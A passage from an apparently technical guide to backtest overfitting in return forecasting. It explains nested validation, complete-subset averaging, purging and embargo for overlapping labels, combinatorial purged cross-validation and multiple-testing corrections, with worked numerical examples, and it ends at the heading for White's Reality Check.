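Their argument is sound if the question is whether a relationship exists at all. An investor also needs to know whether it still holds, because a feature that worked only before 1980 is of no use now. The argument also requires the researcher to know how many candidates to correct for. Correcting for two is easy, and a simple correction for ten would lower the 60% detection rate above to about 25%. But no one can count the features that the profession has tried over several decades, so new data have an advantage that no split of old data can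 offer, whichever test the researcher uses.

### What happened after the backtest

Quantopian was a website where users wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past prices. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 of these algorithms using at least six months of data from after they were developed. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest barely predicted later performance, with an R² below 0.025, equivalent to a correlation below 0.16.

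Overfitting is only part of the reason. Over six months, chance alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even backtests that showed them exactly would have an R² of only about 0.11 against six months of later results.

Their other main result is that the more backtests a user had run, the further the Sharpe ratio fell afterwards. Selection would produce this pattern, but extra noise in the later period or a bad year for all strategies would not. The passages reproduced in Quantpedia's *Quantopian's Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms* describe it as direct evidence of overfitting. It isn't quite proof, since users with weaker ideas may have needed more attempts.

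Wiecki and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict later performance from many characteristics of each backtest, including its volatility and the shape of its return distribution. On held-out strategies, it reached an R² of 0.17, and a portfolio based on its predictions had a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. But most of these strategies were traded over the same later months as the ones in the training set, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the forest may just have learned which styles of trading did well in those months.

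Alpha Architect (2018) summarizes a study of 215 strategies that investment banks developed and promoted to clients. The median strategy performed 73% worse in live use than in its backtest. Banks presumably launch the strategies with the best backtests, and this selection would lead to a large drop in live performance. Competition may also have contributed to the drop by removing real profits.

### Separating luck from competition

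A strategy that did well in a study can fail later because its original returns came from selection luck, or because other traders copied it. The two explanations differ in timing. Selection luck ends with the last month of data the researchers used, whether or not anyone reads their paper. Competition should increase mainly after publication, when more traders know about the signal.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used this difference to study 97 published predictors of stock returns. Compared with the original samples, average returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Luck therefore accounts for at most about 26% of the reported return, and possibly less, since some traders learn of a result before it appears in print. The further drop of 32 percentage points came after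 publication.

The 29,000 mined accounting ratios described in the previous section complicate this explanation, because they lost about as much of their predictability as the published signals did. Traders can't have learned about most of those ratios from journals, but they may have found them independently or traded on similar published signals. More of the ratios' original returns may also have been luck. The timing of publication is therefore not enough to determine how much of the decline comes from competition.

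Correcting for the number of trials, or repeating the selection inside each training period, can remove the upward bias from selection. Neither accounts for traders who later adopt the strategy, which may reduce its returns, so a score that is unbiased for the test period can still be too high for the future.

Most published stock-level signals seem to have some real predictive power. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, examined 153 of them in 93 countries. They estimated all the signals together, so the evidence for each also drew on related signals and other countries, and concluded that the majority can be replicated. Foreign returns are a useful check because researchers found most of these signals in US data, although stock markets move together and so aren't fully independent. Features that forecast a whole market have much less support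 of this kind, as Cooper and Gulen's results for 13 countries show.

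## Nested validation

Cooper and Gulen's simulated investor chose each specification from past returns alone, so luck in the next period could not influence the choice. Nested validation applies this rule to any search by repeating the whole selection inside each training period. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) traces the idea to a 1974 paper by the statistician M. Stone, who called it the "double cross".

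### The algorithm

The method has an outer loop, which only scores, and an inner loop, which makes every choice. For data without a time order, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, describe essentially these steps:

1. Divide the data into outer parts, say ten. Set one aside as outer test data and call the other nine the outer-training data.
2. Divide the outer-training data into inner parts, say five.
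3. Take each candidate, meaning a combination of screening rule, feature subset and model settings. Fit it on four inner parts and score it on the fifth, until each part has served once for scoring. Scaling the features, filling in missing values and screening by correlation all count as fitting, so repeat them every time.
4. Pick the candidate with the best average inner score. Break ties by a rule fixed beforehand, such as taking the smaller subset.
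5. Refit that candidate on all the outer-training data, forecast the outer test data once, and save the forecasts.
6. Go back to step 1 with the next outer part and start the selection afresh.
7. Compute the reported score from the saved forecasts. The inner scores don't enter it.

If the researcher screens features on all the outer-training data before step 2, her inner scores will be too high and she may choose badly, but the outer score will still be a fair measure of her procedure. If she screens on the full data set before step 1, she inflates the outer score as well.

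### The version for returns

With returns, both loops have to move forward in time. Suppose the 720 months of the running example run from January 1966 to December 2025, so that the 240 test months begin in January 2006. To forecast 2006, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Fit all 1,023 subsets of the ten features on 1966–1985.
2. Score each subset on 1986–2005 and keep the one with the highest R².
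3. Refit that subset on 1966–2005.
4. Forecast each month of 2006 and save the twelve forecasts.

For 2007, she fits the subsets on 1966–1986, scores them on 1987–2006, refits the best one on 1966–2006 and forecasts the next twelve months. She can use the 2006 returns to choose a subset without causing a leak because she has already saved her forecasts for that year. (Forecasts of returns over several months would also need gaps between the periods.) After 20 passes, she has 240 monthly forecasts, covering 2006 to 2025, and computes a single out-of-sample R² from all of them, the nested R².

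If none of the ten features predicts returns, the winner in each pass has an average R² of about 1.1% over its validation years. The saved forecasts average about −1.0%, so the nested score correctly shows that the search does worse than the historical mean. The nested score is lower than the −0.6% that the winner of the original search would average on new data, mainly because she refits each winner on data that include the validation years. The chosen features happened to do well in those years, which makes their false slopes larger.

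### What the score measures and which model to use

The nested score estimates how well the whole procedure performs when the researcher searches the ten features this way every year and uses the best-scoring subset for the next twelve months. It doesn't measure the performance of any single subset, because the researcher may choose a different one in every pass.

To get a model for use, she runs the selection once more on all the data, as Wainer and Cawley (2018) explain in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. In January 2026, she would fit the 1,023 subsets on 1966–2005, score them on 2006–2025, and refit the winner on all 60 years. The fitting and scoring repeat her original search, so nested validation leaves her with the same subset and changes only the score she can honestly quote for it. If all ten features are useless,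 that score falls from 1.1% to −1.0% on average, and she should use the historical mean instead.

A nested score can be poor even when one of the features is useful. If one of the ten has a true R² of 0.5%, the nested score still averages about −0.7%, because the search keeps adding useless features to the good one or leaving the good one out.

It helps to report how often each feature was chosen. The software that McFadden, Inglis and Reynolds (2026) describe in *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* does this for medical data. *Performance-Driven Causal Signal Engineering for Financial Markets under Non-Stationarity* (2026) gives similar counts for the settings of a trading signal. A list that changes completely from one pass to the next suggests that the search is mostly fitting noise. But McFadden and colleagues point out that correlated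 features can replace one another, so the list may change while the forecasts stay much the same.

### Tuning on data without any signal

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias in error estimates made without nesting. They generated at least 1,000 artificial data sets for each experiment. Each data set had 6,000 features and 40 samples, split equally between two classes. The classes did not differ, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%.

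Varma and Simon tested two methods. Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the class whose average profile is nearest, and its one setting controls how many features count. A support vector machine draws a boundary between the classes, and theirs used three features and had two settings. For each data set, they tried many values of the settings, kept those with the lowest cross-validated error, and checked the resulting classifier on 20,000 new samples. They then tested nested validation in the same way over many data sets, using shrunken centroids on data without signal and the support vector machine on data in which ten features really differed between the classes.

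| Method and data | Lowest cross-validated error | Nested estimate | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids, no signal | 37.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine, no signal | 41.7% | – | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine, ten real features | – | 35.3% | 32.0% |

These are averages, and for both methods the lowest error was more than 20 points too low in over a fifth of the data sets. With the support vector machine, Varma and Simon properly reselected the features for each held-out sample, so tuning two settings alone created the eight-point bias.

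The nested estimates are slightly too pessimistic. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't explain the 54.2%, since an extra sample doesn't help when there is nothing to learn. A more likely cause is that they held out one sample at a time. This leaves 19 samples in that sample's class and 20 in the other, which biases an uninformed classifier towards the wrong class.

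### Larger searches and stronger signals

Lecocke and Hess (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Univariate and Genetic Algorithm-Based Feature Selection*, compared a small search with a large one on six gene datasets. The small search ranked genes one at a time by a t-test. The large one used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random subsets of genes, keeps those that separate the classes best, and recombines them to form the next generation. They ran the algorithm ten times, each time for 250 generations of 1,000 subsets.

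Lecocke and Hess defined selection bias as the error rate when genes are selected again for each held-out part, minus the error rate when they are selected once using all the samples. The bias averaged 3 percentage points for the t-test and 8 for the genetic algorithm. With repeated selection, the error rates were almost equal, at 14.2% for the t-test and 14.6% for the genetic algorithm. Subtracting the bias gives roughly 11% and 7%, so a researcher who selected genes only once would have concluded that the genetic algorithm was clearly better. Lecocke and Hess think the genetic algorithm had a larger bias because it searches many more combinations of genes and so has more chances to include ones that fit by luck.

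Nesting made much less difference in a study by Popuri, Haince and colleagues (2026), *Smoking-Stratified Signal Decomposition and Feature Selection for Never-Smoker Cancer Classification*. They used blood measurements from 1,038 people to detect cancer, and reduced 129 features to 19 using the whole data set. They scored the model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random cancer patient above a random person without cancer. For people who had never smoked, the AUC fell only from 0.910 to 0.901 when they repeated the selection inside each training part.

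This figure is probably a little too low, because they kept the number of features at 19, which they had also chosen using all the data. It is also large relative to the apparent benefit of selection. A model with all 129 features, and so no selection, scored 0.895. The selected features therefore seemed to add 0.015, and nesting removed more than half of that gain. Inflation has the same effect on a larger scale in a market forecast, because the whole R² measures a gain over a simple benchmark.

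According to *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017), the size of the bias depends on the number of candidates, how correlated their scores are, the sample size, and how much better the best candidate truly is than the rest. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* adds that strongly shrinking the coefficients can make the bias negligible. Popuri and colleagues had a fairly large sample and features that clearly carried information, while Varma and Simon had only 40 samples and features that carried none. Monthly market returns are closer to Varma and Simon's case because, even with hundreds of observations, the best feature is so weak that a useless one can easily score higher by luck.

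Nested validation usually affects the reported score more than the choice of model. Wainer and Cawley compared it with ordinary cross-validation on 115 data sets, using each method to choose among 12 algorithms. The two methods picked the same algorithm 62% of the time, and when they differed, the difference in accuracy was generally too small to matter. Wainer and Cawley limit this conclusion to algorithms with few settings, because the ones they tested had one to three. Even so, boosted trees, which had the most settings, ranked first by ordinary cross-validation and third by nested validation.

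### Costs and limits

The number of models to fit is

outer parts × (inner parts × candidates + 1)

where the 1 is the refit of the winner. Baygin and colleagues give an example with five settings that can each take four values, which makes 1,024 candidates. With ten outer and five inner parts, that requires 51,210 fits. Trying 100 random candidates instead reduces it to 5,010.

Because each pass has a single validation period, the running example needs only 20 × (1,023 + 1) = 20,480 regressions, which a computer can fit in seconds. But with 30 features, there are 5,852,925 subsets of exactly eight, as *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) notes, and over a billion subsets of all sizes. The researcher can shorten a long list with a screen, provided she repeats the screen in every pass.

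A shortage of data is harder to fix. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) notes that nesting is less efficient because it divides the data further. In the first pass of the running example, a feature with a true R² of 0.5% enters the winning subset less than 60% of the time, while each useless feature enters about 35% of the time. A longer validation period would improve the choice of subset but leave fewer months for fitting the subsets or the outer test.

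Searching harder can also make the choice worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier step by step on 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 samples each. The cross-validated error kept falling, but after 30 to 40 steps the average true error began to rise because the tuning had started to fit peculiarities of each data set. Nested validation would not prevent this overfitting, but the outer score would reflect the higher error.

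The outer score is noisy. Over the 240 outer months of the running example, luck gives the nested R² a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Over 24 months, it would be more than four points. *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026) tests stock forecasts for its main portfolio on just two years, the falling market of 2022 and the recovery of 2023. With so few outer periods, it is hard to tell whether a method is good or merely suited those markets. *Calibration Bets on the Past* (2026) has eight test years and 560 training runs, but the runs all use the same eight years with different models and random starting points, so they add little information about other market conditions.

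Some researchers select features once and keep them fixed instead of repeating the selection. In *KellyBoost* (2026), the researchers chose a portfolio method's features and settings together on data from 2003–2012. They refitted the model as time passed, without changing those choices, and measured its performance once on data from 2013 to July 2026. Like nested validation, this keeps selection luck from inflating the reported performance, and it takes much less computation. But it tests only one selection, so an unlucky choice in 2012 would affect all the later results, and those results wouldn't show how the same procedure would have done if it had started in another year.

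Any of these designs becomes invalid if the researcher uses the outer score to revise the procedure. Suppose she dislikes her nested R² of −1.0%, changes the screening rule, and runs everything again. If she tries five procedures this way and reports the best score, her choice among the five is itself an unnested search. This would inflate the reported R² by about 1.5 percentage points on average if the five scores were independent, and by less if the procedures were similar. Baygin and colleagues recommend setting aside a further "lockbox" of data and using it only once, after every decision is final.

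### Averaging many subsets instead of choosing one

A forecaster can also reduce the bias by making fewer choices. Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2013), in *Complete subset regressions*, fit every regression that uses exactly k of the K available features and average all the forecasts, which leaves only k to choose.

Averaging works by shrinking the slopes. Each of the K features appears in a fraction k/K of the regressions. If the features are uncorrelated, a feature's slope is about the same in every regression that includes it and zero in the others, so the average forecast uses k/K times the ordinary slope. With ten features and k = 2, every slope shrinks to a fifth of its size. The table shows the expected R² on new data in the running example, with slopes fitted on 480 months.

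| Features per regression | Regressions averaged | All ten features useless | One feature with a true R² of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.02% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 45 | −0.08% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 120 | −0.19% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 252 | −0.52% | −0.15% |
| 10 | 1 | −2.1% | −1.6% |

The winner of the best-subset search averages −0.6% on new data when all ten features are useless and −0.3% when one is real. Averaging small subsets does better in both cases, but it shrinks the real feature's slope and so loses most of its 0.5%. Knowing the real feature in advance would raise the result to 0.3%, but the search can't reliably find it.

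Elliott and colleagues tested the method on quarterly US stock returns, using data from 1947 onward to forecast 1965–2010. Their 12 standard features give 4,096 possible regressions. Averages of regressions with two, three or four features had the smallest errors. The out-of-sample R² was about one percentage point higher with two or three features per regression than with one. Averages with up to six features per regression beat an average of all 4,096 models.

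Those subset sizes look best in hindsight, so the one-point gain is slightly inflated. The inflation should be small, because there are only 12 sizes and neighbouring sizes give similar forecasts. Elliott and colleagues also used past data to choose the size each quarter. The resulting forecasts still had smaller errors than those from several established methods with settings chosen the same way, including ridge regression and the lasso, which shrinks slopes and sets some to zero.

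In an older version with one feature per regression, Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010), in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, found that the combined forecasts beat the historical average consistently over time, although the individual forecasts did not. *Random Subset Averaging* (2025), which averages regressions on randomly drawn subsets of features, reports lower and steadier errors in forecasting asset returns than those of the lasso and two similar selection methods.

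There is also evidence that the benefit comes from shrinkage and not from finding better features. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) forecasts the US equity premium over 1960–2024 from 15 standard features and adds columns of random numbers to the regression. The random columns can't predict anything, but they absorb part of the fit and so shrink the slopes of the real features. Its forecasts were better than those from the lasso and ridge regression tuned by cross-validation.

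Averaging over subsets needs little extra computing, even for longer feature lists. In simulations with 15 features, Elliott and colleagues got almost the same accuracy from a random quarter of the subsets as from all of them. However, averaging doesn't correct for any hindsight used to choose the feature list.

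## Purging and embargo between training and test periods

Nested validation keeps the test returns out of the choice of features. These returns can still get into the training data if the training and test periods are next to each other, because neighbouring observations may contain some of the same daily returns. The running example doesn't have this problem, since each monthly return covers its own month. But many forecasters predict the return over the next 20 trading days and make a new forecast every day, so consecutive observations share 19 daily returns.

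### Overlapping labels

A label is the outcome that a model tries to forecast. Here the label for day t is the total return over days t + 1 to t + 20, so the labels for two consecutive days share 19 daily returns. If daily returns are independent and equally volatile, labels d days apart have a correlation of (20 − d)/20. The correlation is 0.95 for consecutive days, 0.5 for days 10 days apart, and zero at 20 days or more.

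Overlap inflates a test score only if the model can also tell which training days are close to the test day. Slow-moving features make this possible, because their values today are nearly the same as yesterday's. Take a linear regression on one useless feature, fitted on m training days. The average product of its forecast and the label on test day t, as a fraction of the label's variance, is about

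leak = (1/m) Σₛ ρₓ(t − s)·ρᵧ(t − s)

The sum runs over the training days s, and ρₓ and ρᵧ are the correlations of the feature and of the label with their own values t − s days away. The leak raises the test R² by twice this amount. Each term is a product of the two correlations, so there is no leak if either the feature or the label is uncorrelated with its own values on other days.

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, measured the effect in pure noise by simulating eight series of 3,000 independent daily returns, with 20-day labels and four moving averages of past returns as features. The model's forecast for each test day was the label of the training day with the most similar features. The model's true information coefficient is zero.

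| Method | Share of days tested | Average information coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, days shuffled | 100% | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| 5-fold, contiguous blocks | 100% | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 5-fold, contiguous and purged | 100% | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Walk-forward with a gap | 50% | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last fifth held out, with a gap | 20% | 0.044 | 0.028 |

When Li assigned days to the five parts at random, almost every test day had training days right beside it, and the model copied their labels. An information coefficient of 0.32 would allow an R² of about 10%. A linear regression can't copy neighbouring labels so directly, but the leak still makes a worthless feature look like a good predictor of the market. For one useless feature with a half-life of 100 days, the formula gives an average R² of +0.6% under the same shuffling, when the correct figure is −0.6%.

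With contiguous blocks, only the test days near a block's edges have overlapping neighbours in the training data. The result was close to zero even before Li removed those neighbours, so this experiment is strong evidence against shuffling but doesn't show any benefit from purging. Purging matters more when test blocks are short. If a researcher trains on the latest 1,000 days without a gap, the formula gives these increases in R² for one slow-moving useless feature:

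| Days tested before refitting | Increase in R² |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0.05 points |
| 60 | 0.2 points |
| 20 | 0.7 points |
| 1 | 1.9 points |

A walk-forward evaluation with frequent refitting is therefore the most exposed to this leak, even though it looks like the most realistic design.

### Purging

Suppose testing starts on day 1001, whose label covers days 1002–1021. The label for day 1000 covers days 1001–1020, so the two labels share 19 days. The label for day 982 covers days 983–1002 and shares only day 1002 with the first test label. The researcher therefore removes days 982–1000 from the training data and keeps everything up to day 981, whose label ends on day 1001. Marcos López de Prado, who popularized the method in a 2018 textbook, called this step purging.

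Purging also limits the backtest to information an investor could have had at the time. At the close of day 1001, the latest complete label is the one for day 981, because the label for day 982 still depends on the next day's return. If the researcher has to fit the model the night before, she can't use day 981 either.

She could instead avoid overlap by keeping only every 20th day, but this would reduce 1,000 training observations to 50. Much of the discarded data would be repetition, but purging removes only 19 days.

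### Embargo

In a walk-forward evaluation, all the training data come before the test period, so one gap between them is enough. Cross-validation also trains on data from after the test block, which lets a researcher test every part of the sample and still train on most of it. Li proves that when a method keeps strict time order, the smallest share of the data it trains on and the share it tests can't add up to more than 100%. In five-fold cross-validation the two shares add up to 180%, and the model tested on the earliest block trains entirely on later data.

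Suppose the test block in the example is days 1001–1250, and training resumes afterwards. The last test label covers days 1251–1270. The labels for days 1251–1269 overlap it, so the researcher purges those 19 days too. The label for day 1270 begins on day 1271 and doesn't overlap. But if one of her features is the average return over the past 20 days, its value on day 1270 is the average of the same returns that make up the last test label. Market turbulence can also last for weeks, so the days just after the purge may resemble the test period in ways an investor couldn't have known beforehand.

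The embargo removes more training data after the test block. With a 25-day embargo, the researcher also drops days 1270–1294 and resumes training on day 1295.

Some researchers set the embargo as a fixed percentage of the sample. Li instead recommends a total gap equal to the label's length plus two to three half-lives of the correlation in the features and forecast errors. With 20-day labels and a half-life of ten days, the gap would be 40 to 50 days, which is consistent with the example. A quarter of the correlation remains after two half-lives and an eighth after three, so this gap is not especially strict.

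The rule is impractical for the slowest features. A valuation ratio with a monthly autocorrelation of 0.99 has a half-life of almost six years, so the embargo would last 11 to 17 years. With 60 years of data, each block in five-fold cross-validation is only 12 years long. However, the leak formula suggests that such an embargo is often unnecessary for monthly returns. If the labels don't overlap and the return surprises are independent, a slow-moving feature doesn't create this leak by itself.

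### Purged k-fold cross-validation

For data with overlapping labels, the procedure is:

1. Divide the sample into k contiguous blocks in time order.
2. Set one block aside for testing.
3. From the other blocks, remove every day whose label overlaps a test label.
4. Remove the embargo days after the test block.
5. Fit the model on the remaining days, including any scaling or screening of features, and forecast the test block.
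6. Repeat steps 2–5 for each block, then compute one score from all the forecasts.

The blocks have to be contiguous. If the researcher randomly split 3,000 days into five parts and then purged 19 days on each side of every test day, a training day would remain only if none of the 38 days around it were in the test set. The chance of that is about 0.8³⁸, or 0.02%, so she would usually have no training data left.

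### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

Purged k-fold produces one forecast for each day and so one simulated history. López de Prado's combinatorial version tests several blocks at once, in every possible combination:

1. Divide the sample into N contiguous groups in time order.
2. List every way of choosing k of them as test groups.
3. For each choice, purge and embargo around the test groups, fit the model on the rest, and forecast the test groups.
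4. Combine the forecasts into complete histories, called paths, by taking one forecast of each group for each path.
5. Compute a score for each path.

The number of splits is the number of ways to choose k groups from N, and the number of paths is the number of splits times k/N. With four groups tested two at a time, there are six splits and three paths. The table labels each split by its two test groups and shows which split provides the forecasts for each group.

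| Group forecast | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

The number of paths grows quickly, but the data left for training can shrink quickly too. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) tested a portfolio method with ten groups, eight of them held out at a time, and 21 days each for the purge and the embargo. This gave 45 splits and 36 paths, but each model could train on only two of the ten groups.

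The paths are not independent histories. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, give the example of testing six groups two at a time, which makes 15 splits but only five paths, and warn that this matters when someone treats the number of folds as a sample size. Even five overstates the sample size, because every path covers the same market returns. A trading rule with no fitted settings would get the same score on every path, however lucky it had been. The spread between paths therefore measures how much the score depends on the training data and can't replace a standard error.

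### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Some time-series forecasts don't need a gap between training and test periods. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that standard k-fold cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own past values, provided that the models' errors are uncorrelated. This holds even if days are assigned to folds at random. Neighbouring observations still resemble each other, but a model that captures all of this resemblance leaves uncorrelated errors.

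*Forecasting* (2020) suggests checking the condition with the Ljung–Box test, which looks for correlation between a model's errors and its earlier errors. If the errors are correlated, cross-validation will make the model look more accurate than it is, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains. One remedy, described in *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023), is to hold out one observation at a time and leave a gap on both sides of it.

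Daily forecasts of 20-day returns don't meet the condition even with the best possible model, because today's and tomorrow's forecast errors share 19 daily surprises and are therefore nearly the same. Monthly forecasts of one-month returns come much closer to meeting it. But the proof covers only models that predict a series from its own past, so it doesn't apply directly to models that use features such as the dividend yield or interest rates.

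### The case for the combinatorial method

In *Backtest overfitting in the machine learning era* (2024), Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco compared k-fold, purged k-fold, combinatorial purged cross-validation and walk-forward evaluation on simulated market data. They judged the methods partly by the probability of backtest overfitting, which estimates how often the strategy that looks best during selection does worse than the median strategy on other data. They preferred the combinatorial method. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) says that this method was better at reducing the risk of overfitting in their comparison, but that walk-forward evaluation remains the industry standard for realistic trading simulations.

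Part of the combinatorial method's advantage may come from testing more of the data. In Li's experiment, the standard error was 0.012 for methods that tested every day, 0.015 for the walk-forward evaluation and 0.028 for the last fifth alone. These differences are about as large as expected from the number of test days. A steadier score makes it easier to pick the better model, but the simulation is no more realistic.

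*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticizes the procedure that estimates the probability of backtest overfitting because it ignores the high correlation between its out-of-sample folds. Like the combinatorial method, that procedure reuses the same blocks in many combinations.

The main objection is that a simulated market follows rules chosen by the researcher. If those rules stay the same, data from after the test period are as useful for training as data from before it, and they are safe to use if the gap is long enough. Real markets change, so a model trained on later data may use a relationship that no investor could have known about at the time, and an embargo cannot prevent this. Li therefore recommends purged or combinatorial cross-validation for comparing models when relationships seem stable, and walk-forward evaluation for estimating what an investor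 would have earned.

In walk-forward evaluation, the early models train on little data, and complex models usually need more data than simple ones. Li points out that walk-forward evaluation may therefore favour a simple model even when a complex one would do better on the full sample.

### Gaps inside nested validation

A researcher who selects features by nested validation needs a gap between the training and validation periods and another between the validation and test periods. Suppose she chooses features by their scores on days 751–1000 and tests them from day 1001. If she includes days 982–1000 in the validation scores, she will favour features that happened to predict the returns on days 1002–1020, which are also part of the first test labels. Test returns would then influence her choice of features, even if she purged the data used for the final fit.

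To prevent this, she fits the candidates on days 1–731, scores them on days 751–981, refits the winner on days 1–981, and tests it from day 1001. With k-fold cross-validation, she first purges and embargoes around the outer test block, then divides the remaining data into inner parts with new gaps between them.

Omitting the outer gap does more damage when the validation and test blocks are short. For a slow-moving useless feature, the score over 250 validation days has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the score over the next 250 test days. With 60 validation days and 20 test days, the correlation is about 0.12, so picking the best of many such features by validation score would raise the test score somewhat by chance.

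*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) forecasts rare events in markets up to 20 days ahead. Each fold has at least 756 training dates, a gap of 140 dates, 126 validation dates, another gap of 140, and 126 test dates. The researchers calculated that each gap needed to be about 87 days, including 20 for the longest forecast and seven to confirm that an event had lasted long enough to count. The longer gaps they used take up more dates than validation and testing combined, which is a drawback when data are scarce.

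### Choosing features on a perfectly separated test set

A gap between the training and test periods keeps test returns out of the training data, but it doesn't stop a researcher from choosing the feature with the best test score. If the researcher in the running example removed the last 12 of her 480 training months, a full year would separate her training data from her test period. Choosing among ten useless features by test score would still inflate her reported R² by about 1.7 points, because she would be using the same returns to choose the feature and to compute its score.

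The same inflation occurs in data where time order doesn't matter. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) picked the best of ten model configurations by test score on 2,047 benchmark data sets, which raised the AUC by an average of 0.040 over a configuration picked at random. Some of the gain was probably real, since the best of ten configurations is often better than a random one. The gain was also almost unrelated to data set size, whereas a gain from luck should shrink as data sets get larger.

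A search tends to find misdated features, and Li points out that it also favours whichever candidate best exploits overlapping labels. A researcher comparing a linear regression with the nearest-neighbour model on shuffled data would usually pick the latter, because it is better at copying labels. Purging removes that advantage but not the ordinary effect of luck on which candidate scores best.

An automated search can separate training and test periods carefully and still select its winner from many candidates. The trading platform that Santoni and colleagues describe searches for good strategy settings with a genetic algorithm, which by default runs 20 generations of 50 candidates. The platform can score the candidates by combinatorial purged cross-validation, with a purge and an embargo at the boundaries between training and test periods. Santoni and colleagues acknowledge that the winning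 score is still biased upward, so they test the winner again after the search with statistics that account for the number of candidates.

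## Significance tests for the best of many models

A researcher who has used her test set to choose a model can still test whether the winner beat the benchmark by more than luck would explain. She calculates a corrected p-value, which is how often the best of all the models she tried would do at least this well if none were truly better than the benchmark.

Suppose the best of the 1,023 subsets in the running example has four features and an R² of 2%. If she had chosen that subset in advance, a useless model would have an R² this high less than 1% of the time. But searching all the subsets of ten useless features gives a best R² of at least 2% about 12% of the time, so the corrected p-value is about 12%. Her best subset would need an R² of about 2.5% to be significant at the 5% level after this correction.

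An R² of 3% would have a corrected p-value of about 2%, which is good evidence that at least one of the ten features has some predictive power. However, the 3% would still be inflated, because these tests correct only the p-value.

### Correcting a list of p-values

The simplest corrections need only the p-value of each test and the number of tests. The table applies four of them, at the 5% level, to one invented p-value for each of ten features. Each correction's column gives its cutoff for the p-value in each row.

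| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
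| 7 | 0.048 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.470 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |
| Features accepted | 7 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. If all ten features are useless, each has a 0.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%, however the tests are correlated.

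Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and accepts at least as many features. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The divisor can drop from 10 to 9 because, if the first accepted feature is useful, at most nine useless features remain. Here the third feature passes, since its p-value of 0.006 is below the threshold of 0.0063, and the fourth fails.

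The other two procedures control the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those accepted. In the Benjamini–Hochberg version, the cutoff for the i-th smallest p-value is 0.05 × i/10. The researcher finds the largest p-value below its cutoff and accepts that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value. The fifth p-value is above its cutoff, but the sixth is below its cutoff, so she accepts all six.

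That procedure is valid when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any kind of dependence. It divides each cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93, and only two features pass here.

Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense for a researcher compiling a long list of features who can tolerate a few mistakes, but it gives less assurance about any single feature on the list. To claim that the best feature works, the researcher should use the Bonferroni or Holm p-value, which is 10 × 0.001, or 1%. *Backtesting* also converts a corrected p-value back into a reduced Sharpe ratio. The next section covers this kind of correction.

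The Bonferroni correction is much too strict for overlapping models. In the running example, it would multiply the winner's p-value by 1,023 and give a corrected value of 1, although the true figure is about 12%. Picking the best of the 1,023 subsets benefits from luck only about as much as picking the best of a dozen independent trials. A better test must account for the correlations between models.

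### White's Reality Check

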